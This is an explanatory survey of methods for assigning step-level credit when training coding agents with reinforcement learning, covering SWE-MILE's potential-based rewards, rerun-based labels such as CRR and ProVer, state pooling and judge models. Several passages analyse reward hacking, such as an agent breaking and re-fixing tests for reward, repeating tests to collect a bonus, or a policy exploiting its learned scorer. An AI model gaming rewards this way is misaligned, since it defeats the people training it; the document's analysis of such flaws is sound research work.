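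On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 26.0% of tasks before training, 34.6% after training on the final verdict and 38.3% after training with CodeLift. Xu and colleagues also adapted VeRPO's weights to repositories, but the agent trained with them solved 34.5%, no better than with the final verdict. On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, it solved 19.5% with VeRPO's weights, compared with 16.5% with the final verdict and 20.2% with CodeLift.

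CodeLift also scores unfinished work. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the method takes a snapshot of the code and runs the hidden tests on it. If the hidden test results have changed, the steps since the last change receive the snapshot's score minus the average final score of the other runs. In the date example, the agent runs tests in step 5, when the code scores 0.25 and the other runs average 0.36. Steps 1 to 5 get −0.11 and steps 6 to 8 get +0.64. The method now penalizes the search that found both files, even though the run succeeded, because it judges the half-finished repair as if the agent had submitted it. Even so, the snapshots raised scores by 2.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3 on SWE-bench Pro.

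### Rewarding the change that each step makes

SWE-MILE avoids that penalty by scoring the change a step makes instead of the state it leaves behind. Cui and colleagues assign each point in a run a number called the potential. A step's score is the potential after it minus the potential before it. The potential has two parts.

The navigation potential, Φ_nav, measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. Relevant files are those in the dataset's annotations or in the reference patch. Each file scores 0 if the agent has not come across it, 0.2 if its path has appeared in search results, and 1 if the agent has seen its contents. Φ_nav is the average of these scores. A file keeps its highest score, so rereading it adds nothing. A failed attempt to read a file also adds nothing.

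The verification potential measures the state of the tests:

Φ_ver = p − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b

where p is the share of target tests that now pass, b is the share of regression tests that now fail, and the square bracket is 1 if any regression test fails and 0 otherwise. The fixed deduction of 0.1 makes a single broken test noticeable even among thousands. Because p and b are separate shares, the number of regression tests cannot drown out the target tests. Within each category, however, every test still counts the same, which Cui and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

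The total potential and the step reward are

Φ = 0.05 × Φ_nav + 0.2 × Φ_ver

rₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

After step 4 of the date example, p = 2/4 and b = 1/200, so Φ_ver = 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.0025 = 0.3975. The edit receives 0.2 times that, or 0.0795.

Useful edits often depend on earlier searches, so each step also receives a share of the rewards that come after it:

Cₜ = rₜ + 0.2 × (0.9 rₜ₊₁ + 0.81 rₜ₊₂ + 0.729 rₜ₊₃ + …)

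Cui and colleagues call the second term backward credit. A malformed command costs a further 0.25. For the eight-step run, the calculation gives:

| Step | Φ_nav | Φ_ver | Step reward r | With backward credit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 0.2 | 0 | +0.01 | 0.040 |
| 2. Read A | 0.6 | 0 | +0.02 | 0.050 |
| 3. Read irrelevant file | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 4. Edit A | 0.6 | 0.3975 | +0.0795 | 0.100 |
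| 5. Run tests | 0.6 | 0.3975 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 6. Read B | 1 | 0.3975 | +0.02 | 0.042 |
| 7. Edit B | 1 | 1 | +0.1205 | 0.121 |
| 8. Submit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The step rewards sum to 0.25. The two edits get most of it, and the repair of B gets more than the edit to A because it also removes the regression. The backward credit is the weak point because it depends on how soon progress follows a step, not on whether the step contributed to it. Step 3, which involved an irrelevant file, gets 0.033, while the test run in step 5, which led the agent to file B, gets only 0.023.

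The last operation adds C to the outcome advantage. In the group with two successes out of eight, each step of this run started with an advantage of 0.86. The advantages now range from 0.86 for submitting to 0.98 for the edit to B. In the failed run that found both files but never edited B, every step started at −0.29. With the step credit, the search gets −0.26 and the half-right edit gets −0.21, so the update still makes both less likely, but by a smaller amount.

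Partial progress could matter most when every run in a group fails, since C would then be the only signal, but SWE-MILE discards those groups. CodeLift keeps them if the patches' test results differ. On average, 75.1% of its groups had a usable signal, compared with 47.9% under the all-or-nothing reward.

### A second sandbox for the tests

Verification requires running the tests after every edit, which would keep the agent waiting. SWE-MILE therefore gives each run two identical sandboxes. The agent works in the first, and whenever one of its actions changes the repository, the second repeats that action and runs the tests while the agent continues.

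Across 9,600 training runs, the second sandbox tested the code about four times per run, and each check took about nine seconds. Waiting for each check to finish would have added about 36 seconds to a run in which the model spent 327 seconds generating text. Running the checks in parallel reduced the delay to about two seconds. The method relies on the same edits producing the same repository in both sandboxes. Cui and colleagues note that this is usually true for coding agents but less so for agents that use live websites.

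### What the shaping theorem guarantees

Rewarding progress can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist got a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles. A coding agent rewarded each time it made a failing test pass, with no penalty for breaking a passing one, could similarly learn to break and fix the same test repeatedly.

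Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this with the kind of difference that SWE-MILE uses. They add a reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. Their theorem says that, under certain conditions, the best policies with the extra reward are the same as the best policies without it. The technique is known as potential-based reward shaping.

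A short calculation shows why circling earns nothing. Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards over a run of T steps are

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to the last potential minus the first. An agent that breaks something and lowers the potential by d loses d, then earns it back if it restores the old state. Undoing the repair of B in step 7 and redoing it would earn −0.1205 + 0.1205 = 0.

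Cui and colleagues say this work inspired them, and they argue that potential differences "naturally prevent reward hacking". But SWE-MILE changes the scheme in several ways. Its navigation potential depends on everything the agent has read so far, not only on the current repository. This particular change is harmless, because *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on history.

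A nonzero potential at the end of a run is a more serious problem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential the previous one added, so some of the bonus remains unless the last state has a potential of zero. SWE-MILE's successful run ends at a potential of 0.25, and failed runs keep whatever potential they have reached.

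That can change which policy is best. For example, two policies might both read files A and B. The first then attempts a full repair, which works 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The second always repairs three of the four target tests and never the fourth. Judged by the outcome alone, the first policy is better, averaging 0.10 against 0. With the potentials added, the first averages 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.17 and the second gets 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so maximising this total would favour the second policy, even though it never fixes the bug.

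Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee but remove the partial credit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when only reaching the goal earns a reward, all runs that miss it then have the same return. Its method leaves the final potential above zero, giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

The guarantee also assumes that the credit for an action includes all the reward that follows it. With a final potential of zero, the extra rewards from step t onwards sum to −Φₜ₋₁. That number was fixed before the agent chose its action, so it works as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. SWE-MILE instead credits each step with its own difference in full and at most 18% of any later difference. This weighting lets it favour one step over another, but it also means the guarantee no longer applies.

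This rule still doesn't reward breaking something on purpose. Even if the very next step repairs the damage, the breaking step gets −d + 0.18d = −0.82d. But the rule can also penalize legitimate work that has to pass through a broken state. Suppose an agent restructures a function and breaks 20 of the 200 regression tests, and a later edit restores them and fixes the whole bug. The first edit loses 0.03 and the second gains 0.23. Backward credit makes up for the first edit's loss only if the second edit follows within four steps. If it comes later, the necessary first edit has a negative step credit, although in a successful run the outcome advantage would easily outweigh it.

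Clipping breaks the telescoping sum, so the guarantee does not carry over to SWE-MILE. When an agent builds a whole repository from a specification, SWE-MILE counts passing tests instead of using the share that pass, limits the change in any one step to between −6 and +3, and multiplies it by 0.1. An agent that breaks 20 tests at once loses 0.6. If it then repairs them over seven steps, no more than three at a time, it gains 2.0 and ends up 1.4 ahead. If the breaking step got full credit for those later rewards, training would encourage this behavior. SWE-MILE happens to prevent it by giving steps only limited credit for later rewards, which leaves the breaking step with about −0.33. The protection therefore comes mostly from the immediate penalty.

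### Results on repositories

Cui and colleagues compared SWE-MILE with GRPO and four other methods that add feedback during or about the run. G-RA rewards well-formed tool use if the outcome is good enough, SWE-TRACE has a language model grade the run against a list of criteria, and GiGPO and GraphGPO compare runs that pass through matching states. All of them started from Qwen3.5-9B and used the same training tasks as GRPO. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

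| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Steps per run on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2 | 33.9 | 113.5 |
| G-RA | 57.9 | 34.1 | 107.4 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5 | 36.6 | 117.3 |
| GiGPO | 58.4 | 34.7 | 93.5 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9 | 35.1 | 91.4 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 |

SWE-MILE roughly doubled GRPO's improvement over the untrained model and needed far fewer steps. Access to extra information cannot fully explain this, since the versions of GiGPO and GraphGPO in this comparison also used intermediate test results and the list of relevant files. The results should still be treated with caution, because Cui and colleagues implemented all the rival methods themselves and had no public code for G-RA and SWE-TRACE. For every method, they report the best of the checkpoints they evaluated and don't measure how much results vary between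 training runs.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Steps per run on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 |
| No navigation potential | 62.0 | 38.0 | 87.3 |
| No verification potential | 60.7 | 35.8 | 96.4 |
| No backward credit | 61.4 | 38.3 | 94.4 |
| Neither potential | 59.4 | 34.7 | 115.5 |
| GRPO's outcome advantage instead of RLOO's | 62.7 | 38.2 | 89.2 |
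| Shell commands as the only tools | 62.2 | 38.6 | 85.2 |

Without either potential, the agent still scores slightly above GRPO, so step credit accounts for about 4.5 points of its lead on each benchmark. Test results matter more than finding files. Backward credit also helps, even though it divides rewards crudely.

The shorter runs may have a second cause. If an agent fixes the bug but keeps working until it reaches the step or context limit, SWE-MILE reduces its outcome reward, with earlier fixes getting lower rewards. Such a run gets 0.25 if the fix came at step 50 of 200. The version without potentials gives all such runs 0.6, which gives the agent less incentive to stop once the bug is fixed.

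The method also helped with building whole repositories. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was trained on 3,675 of these tasks, without the navigation potential. On NL2Repo-Bench, which has 104 tasks, it scored 25.7 before training, 28.0 after GRPO and 33.1 after SWE-MILE. On the 50 tasks of Doc2Repo, the scores were 48.4, 51.3 and 54.7. But the labels took far longer to produce. Each check took about 309 seconds and a run needed about 27 of them, so half an hour of agent work required more than two hours of testing. Cui and colleagues used four extra sandboxes per run and let the checks continue while other runs were in progress.

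When Cui and colleagues raised the weight of either potential, scores on both bug-fixing benchmarks first rose and then fell, with a steeper fall for the verification weight. They suggest that overly strong step feedback discourages exploration. In the date example, raising the verification weight from 0.2 to 1 would move the half-right edit in the failed run from −0.21 to +0.11, so partial progress would outweigh the run's failure.

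## Labelling steps by rerunning the agent from a midpoint

The test run in step 5 of the date example fixes nothing, but it makes the agent much more likely to finish the repair. A trainer can measure that gain by rerunning the agent several times from just before step 5 and several times from just after it, then comparing the success rates.

### The change in the chance of success

The state value V(s) is the probability that the current policy will pass all the tests if it carries on from state s. The state includes the repository and everything the agent has read so far. The action value Q(s, a) is the probability of success if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The advantage of the action is

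Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, the action leads to one particular next state s′, and Q(s, a) equals V(s′). The advantage is then the change in the success rate from one side of the step to the other. Here are some invented values for the eight-step run:

| After step | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | |
| 1. Search | 0.28 | +0.03 |
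| 2. Read A | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| 3. Read irrelevant file | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4. Edit A | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 5. Run tests | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| 6. Read B | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| 7. Edit B | 1.00 | +0.15 |
| 8. Submit | 1.00 | 0 |

The changes sum to 0.75, which is the reward (1) minus the success rate at the start. Most of the credit goes to running the tests and reading B, while SWE-MILE's step rewards went mostly to the two edits. In the failed run that found both files and then submitted a half-finished repair, the search would still get a small positive credit, and the decision to submit would get a large negative one.

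These numbers are specific to one agent, so the labels go out of date as training changes the policy. For example, an agent that always checks which other code uses a function before editing it would gain little from step 5.

The true values are unknown, so the trainer estimates them by sampling (the Monte Carlo method). The agent continues K times from state s, and the estimate is the share of those reruns that succeed. If three of eight reruns succeed, the estimate is 0.375. A soft label is that fraction itself. A hard label is 1 if at least one rerun succeeds and 0 otherwise, as in the line labels of Dai and colleagues. Hard labels hide large differences in the chance of success. With eight reruns, a state with a 25% chance of success gets a label of 1 about 90% of the time, and a state with a 60% chance gets it almost always.

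### How many reruns a label needs

Starting from a midpoint avoids repeating the earlier steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) shows that if the shared opening takes C_p compute and each continuation takes C_c, then K separate runs take K(C_p + C_c), while K branches from one opening take C_p + K·C_c. For a run of 100 steps and eight branches, branching halfway through takes 450 steps instead of 800. Branching after step 10 takes 730, so labelling early decisions takes nearly as many steps as full runs.

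The larger problem is noise. Suppose one action leads to success 70% of the time and its alternative 50% of the time. A trainer who tries each once and subtracts the results gets an expected difference of 0.2. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.46, so the standard deviation is about 0.68, more than three times the effect. The two results are equal in half of the pairs, only the better action succeeds in 35%, and only the worse one succeeds in 15%. The trainer needs 0.46 / 0.1² = 46 pairs to bring the standard error down to 0.1. With 46 reruns from each of the 47 steps in an average SWE-MILE run, labelling a single run would take more than 2,100 partial runs.

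Much of this noise comes from what happens after the step. *RTPO* (2026) notes that even a strong action can receive a reward of 0 if the agent makes a mistake later, which happens often while the agent is still poorly trained.

Training doesn't require a precise label for every step. A trainer can use a few reruns per step and let the noise average out over many steps, or train a model on the noisy estimates so that it combines information from similar steps.

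### AgentPRM: training a scorer on the estimates

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, took the second route. His method, AgentPRM, alternates between training a step scorer and training the policy. It has three stages:

1. The current policy attempts the same tasks many times. Whenever several runs take the same action in the same state, AgentPRM averages their later rewards to get an estimate Q̂(s, a) between 0 and 1.
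2. A language model with parameters φ learns to predict these estimates.
3. The policy trains to choose actions that the scorer rates highly, and the cycle starts again with new runs.

The loss in the second stage is

L(φ) = −E[ Q̂ log Q_φ(s, a) + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q_φ(s, a)) ]

This is the usual loss for yes-or-no classification, except that the label is a fraction. If the estimate for a step is 0.375, the loss is smallest when the scorer predicts 0.375. In the third stage, a penalty keeps the new policy close to the previous one, because the scorer was trained only on states that the previous policy reached.

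Choudhury used Llama 3.2 3B as both scorer and policy in the simulated household ALFWorld, with 10,000 runs per cycle. On unfamiliar tasks, the policy's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1% over three cycles. The success rate reached 91.0% when the final policy proposed 16 responses at each step and a scorer picked the best.

After 400 updates of training against one scorer, the policy's success rate began to fall from 82% towards 70%, while the scorer's average rating kept rising. Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit them, but all their ratings rose together.

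AgentPRM averages results over separate runs that happen to reach the same state, and never restarts a run from a midpoint. Runs often reach the same state in a small simulated house. If a coding agent's states never recur, each average covers a single run, and every step in that run gets the run's pass or fail as its label (apart from any discount for delay). The scorer would then have to learn from the text alone which steps tend to appear in successful runs.

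### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

A trainer can save and restore a sandboxed repository. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test individual decisions. After the agent finishes a run, the method, CRR, picks up to four steps and reruns each one once with a different action.

CRR ranks the steps by

score = H × (1 + 0.6 × type)

H is the entropy of the policy's choice at that step, which measures how uncertain the choice was. The type value is 1 for an edit, 0.75 for a shell command (including a search), 0.25 for a focused test run and 0 for reading a file. A read needs 1.6 times the entropy of an edit to rank as high. CRR ignores steps with an entropy of 0.4 or less, where the agent had no serious alternative, and it never picks the final submission.

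For each chosen step, CRR restores the state just before it and samples another action from the policy, rejecting the original one. The agent then continues until it submits or reaches the limit of 50 steps. The original run remains the training example, and the chosen step gets

Adv = R(original run) − R(alternative run)

which is 1, 0 or −1. All other steps keep the reward minus the group's average.

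In the date example, two of eight attempts succeed, so the steps of a successful run start at 0.75. If CRR picks the edit in step 4, that step gets 1 if the alternative edit ends in failure and 0 if it also succeeds. In the failed run that found both files, every step starts at −0.25, and the search step changes to 0 if a different search also ends in failure. But that run failed because it submitted too early, and CRR never tests submissions, so the submission step keeps its −0.25.

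Li and colleagues describe a training run in which the agent repaired a validation bug but made a typo in an error message, which a hidden test caught. An alternative edit at the same step had the correct message and passed, so the original edit got −1. They acknowledge that one pair of runs cannot prove that a particular action caused the result.

The comparison also differs slightly from the advantage defined above. CRR estimates how much better an action is than the other actions the agent might have taken, whereas V(s) averages over all actions, including the one it took. If the agent takes the action with probability p and the alternatives come from the same policy, then

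Q(s, a) − V(s) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − average Q of the alternatives)

For an action that the agent takes 80% of the time, CRR's figure is on average five times the ordinary advantage. CRR therefore gives extra weight to the actions the agent takes most often at the steps CRR selects, and its update no longer follows the exact gradient of the success rate.

### What the reruns bought

The experiments used Qwen3-14B, 3,472 repository tasks and eight H100 GPUs. Before training, the model solved about 23% of SWE-bench Verified. The table compares CRR with GRPO and SWE-TRACE, which relies on a language model's grades. All three methods used 24,000 ordinary runs for training, and the scores are averages over three training runs. SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench are collections of newer repository tasks.

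| | GRPO | SWE-TRACE | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, % solved | 36.4 | 39.1 | 41.7 |
| SWE-bench Live, % solved | 31.1 | 33.7 | 35.9 |
| SWE-rebench, % solved | 27.9 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| GPU-hours | 188 | 233 | 321 |

CRR used 71% more GPU time than GRPO, so Li and colleagues also let GRPO train for the same 40 hours on the same machine. GRPO completed 37,824 runs in that time, but the extra runs had almost stopped improving its score, which reached 36.7% on SWE-bench Verified, five points below CRR's. Combining CRR with SWE-TRACE raised the score to 44.9%.

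CRR's advantage over GRPO depends on restoring sandboxes quickly. For a batch of 64 runs, saving and restoring sandboxes added 36 seconds, more than the 28 seconds spent running the agent from the restored points. In smaller experiments with 48 GPU-hours and one training run each, Li and colleagues made saving, restoring and replaying slower. At normal speed, CRR solved 36.2% and GRPO 33.4%. When these steps took twice as long, CRR solved 34.8%. When they took four times as long, CRR completed fewer than half as many runs and solved 33.2%, no better than GRPO.

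Restoration must also be reliable, or a flaky test result could be mistaken for the effect of an action. Li and colleagues ran the reference patch for each candidate task three times and dropped the task if any test result changed, which removed 6.8% of one source collection and 9.4% of the other. They also froze the versions of downloadable packages and replayed recorded web responses. When they deliberately disturbed 10% of the replayed steps, CRR's score fell from 36.2% to 34.8%.

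An alternative to CRR is to train on the original run or its branch, whichever turned out better. Li and colleagues tested this, choosing steps the same way and using the same number of branches per run and 48 GPU-hours for each method. Plain GRPO solved 33.3%, GRPO with branch selection 34.4% and CRR 36.2%, averaged over three training runs. Selection replaced only 12% of the original runs, because a branch had to succeed where the original had failed. When the original succeeds and the branch fails, selection does not use the branch, but CRR raises the credit of the original action. The experiment did not test other uses of branches, such as turning them into preference pairs.

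With four reruns available per run, spreading them over more steps worked better. One rerun at each of four steps gave 36.2%, two at each of two steps gave 35.8%, and four at a single step gave 35.0%. Each figure comes from one training run, but the results fit the argument that noise matters less when the update averages over many decisions.

CRR also changed how the agent failed. Li and colleagues counted a failure as a partial fix when the patch repaired the original bug but missed a necessary change elsewhere, such as in the code that calls the repaired function. Partial fixes fell from about 25% of all tasks under GRPO to 14% under CRR, and unrelated regressions fell from 12% to 7%. But failures that their classifier could not categorize rose from zero to 11%, so part of the apparent improvement may be a change in how failures were classified. Edits in the wrong place were about as common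 under both methods, at 22% and 23%.

### Pooling runs that pass through the same state

GRPO already samples several attempts at each task. If the agent reaches the same state in two attempts and then takes different actions, the trainer can compare those actions without any reruns.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced this idea as GiGPO. GiGPO collects every action taken from the same state across the group of runs. Each action's return is the final reward, discounted for the number of steps still to go. Its step advantage is that return minus the average for the state, optionally divided by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds this step advantage to the run's ordinary advantage.

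GiGPO's example comes from WebShop, a simulated shop. In one run, the agent opens the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it moves on to the next page of results and never finds the right item. With an assumed discount of 0.95 per step, opening the first item has a return of 0.95, opening the second 0.86 and moving on 0. The average is 0.60, so the step advantages are +0.35, +0.26 and −0.60. Opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the run later succeeded, but less than opening the right one. With Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop, with almost no extra computing time.

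A failed run can contain good steps that this method still marks down, because their returns are zero. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, estimated that early in training on ALFWorld, 22.0% of the steps in failed runs made progress, while 65.3% of the steps in successful runs did not. Their method, GraphGPO, merges all the runs on a task into one graph. Each state is a point and each action an arrow to the next state. GraphGPO finds the cheapest known route from every state to success, d(s), and rewards an action by

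ω^(d(s′) + c)

where c is the cost of the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and ω is a constant between 0 and 1. It then compares each action with the others taken from the same state. A state with no known route to success gets a distance one greater than the largest known distance. In the shop example, opening the first item leaves the agent one purchase away from success. Opening the second leaves it three actions away, and the next page is a dead end.

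An action in a failed run can therefore receive credit if it led to a state from which another run succeeded. However, the estimate is optimistic because it uses the best route any run found and ignores how often the agent follows it. A state from which one run in eight succeeded by luck can score as high as one from which all eight succeeded.

### Why repositories rarely produce matching states

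Pooling works only if states recur. Feng and colleagues found that more than 65% of states in ALFWorld did. ALFWorld and WebShop are also small environments. When *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reran GraphGPO, it limited runs to 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, and the agent saw only its two most recent steps.

For a coding agent, it isn't obvious what should count as the same state. If the state is the agent's full history, two runs almost never match after the first few steps, since even a slightly different search command makes their histories differ. When a state occurs only once, GraphGPO gives the step no credit of its own, so the step keeps just the run's overall advantage. If the state is only the contents of the repository, matches are common but misleading. Steps 1 to 4 of the date example all start from the same untouched code,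 although the agent has gathered much more information by step 4. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem context inconsistency. Steps in one group may have different histories, which makes their estimated advantages unreliable.

In *RTMC*, Wang, Zheng and Xu (2026) try a compromise for repositories, replacing each action with a short signature that records its type, the file and a few details. Reading a file with a shell command gets the same signature as reading it with the agent's file viewer. Signatures group partial reads into blocks of 100 lines, include a short hash of the changed text for edits, and record whether test runs succeeded. A state's signature summarises the effect of all earlier actions, so two agents' states can match even if the agents worded their commands differently.

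RTMC then estimates Q as the average return of the runs that took the same action from the same state, and V as the average return of all runs that reached the state. *Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that this is essentially the same estimate as GiGPO's. For coding agents, RTMC mainly adds the signatures.

Even with signatures, only one run visits many of the states. The estimates of Q and V are then equal, and the advantage is zero. RTMC therefore mixes V with the group's overall success rate, which counts as two extra visits. For a state that n runs have visited,

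V′ = (n × V + 2 × group success rate) / (n + 2)

With n = 1 and ignoring discounting, the advantage is two thirds of the difference between the run's reward and the group's success rate. In the date example, every such step gets +0.50 in a successful run and −0.17 in a failed one, so the credit is still flat, only smaller.

Discounting also penalizes an agent for running its tests before submitting, because it then succeeds one step later. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the return is 0.98 with a test run and 1.0 without. To offset this, they add 0.05 for each test run after an edit. They describe the bonus as potential-based shaping, but a fixed reward for an action is not a difference between potentials. An agent that kept repeating its tests would lose about 0.02 to discounting and gain 0.05 from the bonus each time.

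An agent trained with RTMC solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 3.2 points more than one trained with GRPO. Some of that gain came from adding step rewards before the pooled estimates, so pooling alone contributed less than 3.2 points. Cui and colleagues also saw only small gains from GiGPO and GraphGPO on the same benchmark.

### Rerunning only around a likely turning point

Reruns give better evidence than chance matches, but most steps in a run aren't worth rerunning from. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to choose which steps to test. Their method, ProVer, applies to groups of attempts in which some, but fewer than half, succeed. A judging model, GPT-5.4 mini, compares one successful run with the failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four steps that may explain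 the difference. The agent then continues eight times from the state before the segment and eight times from the state after it. If the success rate is higher from the later state, ProVer adds the difference to the advantage of the steps in the segment. Otherwise it leaves their advantage unchanged.

In the date example, the judge might compare the successful run with the one that submitted too early and propose steps 5 and 6, in which the agent runs the tests and reads B. If three of eight reruns starting before step 5 succeed, and seven of eight starting after step 6 do, the success rate rises by 0.5. The advantage of those two steps then rises from 0.75 to 1.25, and the other steps stay at 0.75.

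ProVer never uses the judge's opinion as a reward, so a bad proposal mostly wastes reruns. But eight reruns on each side still give noisy estimates, and ProVer keeps only the positive results. A segment that made no difference to an agent with a 50% success rate would still appear helpful about 40% of the time, with an average bonus of 0.24 in those cases.

Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with two and four billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and a task that involves searching documents for answers. The table gives the average score over the three:

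| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| Reruns at fixed segment boundaries (SPO-chain) | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| Credit directly from the judging model (CriticSearch) | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Giving ordinary GRPO the same number of extra runs didn't help. The gain also depended on choosing the segment well. When Jung and colleagues picked segments at random for the 4B model and kept everything else the same, the average fell to 59.7, slightly below plain GRPO. On the search task, 62.5% of the judge's segments raised the success rate, compared with 19.5% of the random ones. A larger judge, GPT-5.4, did no better than the mini version. The reported variation comes from repeating the evaluations, not the training, so the smaller differences between methods may not recur if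 the models are trained again.

For the 4B model, ProVer generated 2.4% to 16.8% more text than GRPO, depending on the environment. None of the three environments involves programming, and restoring a repository with its installed software would probably take more resources than restoring a simulated shop. However, ProVer needs 16 reruns for a group of eight attempts, while CRR uses up to 32.

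## Labelling steps with a judging model

Tests and reruns measure how a step changed the code or the agent's chances of success. A trainer can instead have another language model judge the step. ProVer used such a judge only to pick steps worth rerunning, but other methods train directly on the judge's verdicts. Using the verdicts directly takes much less compute than reruns, and a judge can also assess steps that change no test result, such as reading a file.

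A judge's verdict depends on what it sees. In step 5 of the date example, the agent runs the library's tests. A judge that sees only the history and the proposed action can tell that testing after an edit is sensible. If it also sees the result, it knows that the tests exposed a failure. The rest of the run shows that this failure led the agent to file B, and the reference patch confirms that B had to change. The judge can see the rest of the run and the patch only in training, because an agent working on a new bug has neither a finished run nor a known fix.

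Judges also differ in what they return. Some are trained to give a single action a numerical score. Others grade the agent's conduct over a whole run against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A general-purpose model can also answer a question about each step without being trained for the task.

### A trained scorer for single actions

In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) trained a scorer on labels from hand-written rules. An agent first attempted the 1,794 SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set. The rules rewarded each action for running without errors, opening relevant files, changing the right file, improving test results and not repeating earlier actions. To get the final labels, Dihan and Khan added a discounted share of later rewards to each one and scaled the results to between 0 and 1.

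The scorer is a language model with a scalar head, a small extra network that converts the model's internal representation of the last token into one number. Its input is the bug report, the recent history and a proposed action, but not the action's result. Training on more than 15,000 examples minimised the squared difference between this number and the label, so at best the scorer learns to predict the label the rules would have produced.

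Dihan and Khan did not train the agent on these scores. At run time, the scorer rates several candidate actions at each step, and the agent executes the one with the highest score. They tested this with GPT-5 mini on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 30 steps. The agent solved 51% with the scorer and 57% without it. The scorer reduced the number of steps per task from 15.2 to 12.2 but raised the cost per task from $0.029 to $0.053.

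A six-point gap on 100 tasks could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the scorer helped. The rules seem to be the weakness, since the average step reward was nearly the same on solved tasks (0.489) as on unsolved ones (0.482). In the date example, the half-right edit in step 4 would satisfy most of the rules because it runs without errors and changes a file that needs changing.

### Written warnings during the run

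Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Agents go Astray* that a judging model can help a coding agent without changing the agent's weights. Their judge, SWE-PRM, reads a run in progress and sends the agent written feedback based on a list of common kinds of wasted effort, such as redundant exploration, loops and continuing after reaching a solution. With proprietary models as judges, the agent solved 50.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 40.0%. The gains were largest on medium and hard tasks, runs became shorter, and the extra cost was as low as $0.20.

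Judges that had the list of faults did better than both judges without it and judges that told the agent exactly what to do next. This suggests that the judge was not simply fixing the bugs for the agent, although a strong judge may still pass on knowledge that the agent lacks. An agent can also ignore a mistaken written warning, whereas SWE-Shepherd's agent had to take the action with the highest score.

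### Grading the whole run against a rubric

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, used a judge as part of the training reward. For each bug, a model writes a rubric with weighted criteria. They cover which files and functions should matter, what kind of edit to expect, whether the agent avoids pointless repetition, and how many steps are reasonable. The score of a run is

s = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K

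where w is the weight of a criterion and q, between 0 and 1, is how well the run meets it. A rubric for the date bug might give 0.4 for reading both A and B, 0.4 for changing both, and 0.2 for testing after the last edit. The failed run that read both files, changed only A and submitted without testing would score 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. A run that read A and changed nothing would score 0.2.

The judge learned from pairs of runs on the same bug. In some pairs, one run passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both runs were plausible, and the general-purpose model MiniMax 2.5 preferred the conduct of one of them under the rubric. The loss for a pair is

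L = −log σ(s_better − s_worse)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the judge puts the better run further ahead.

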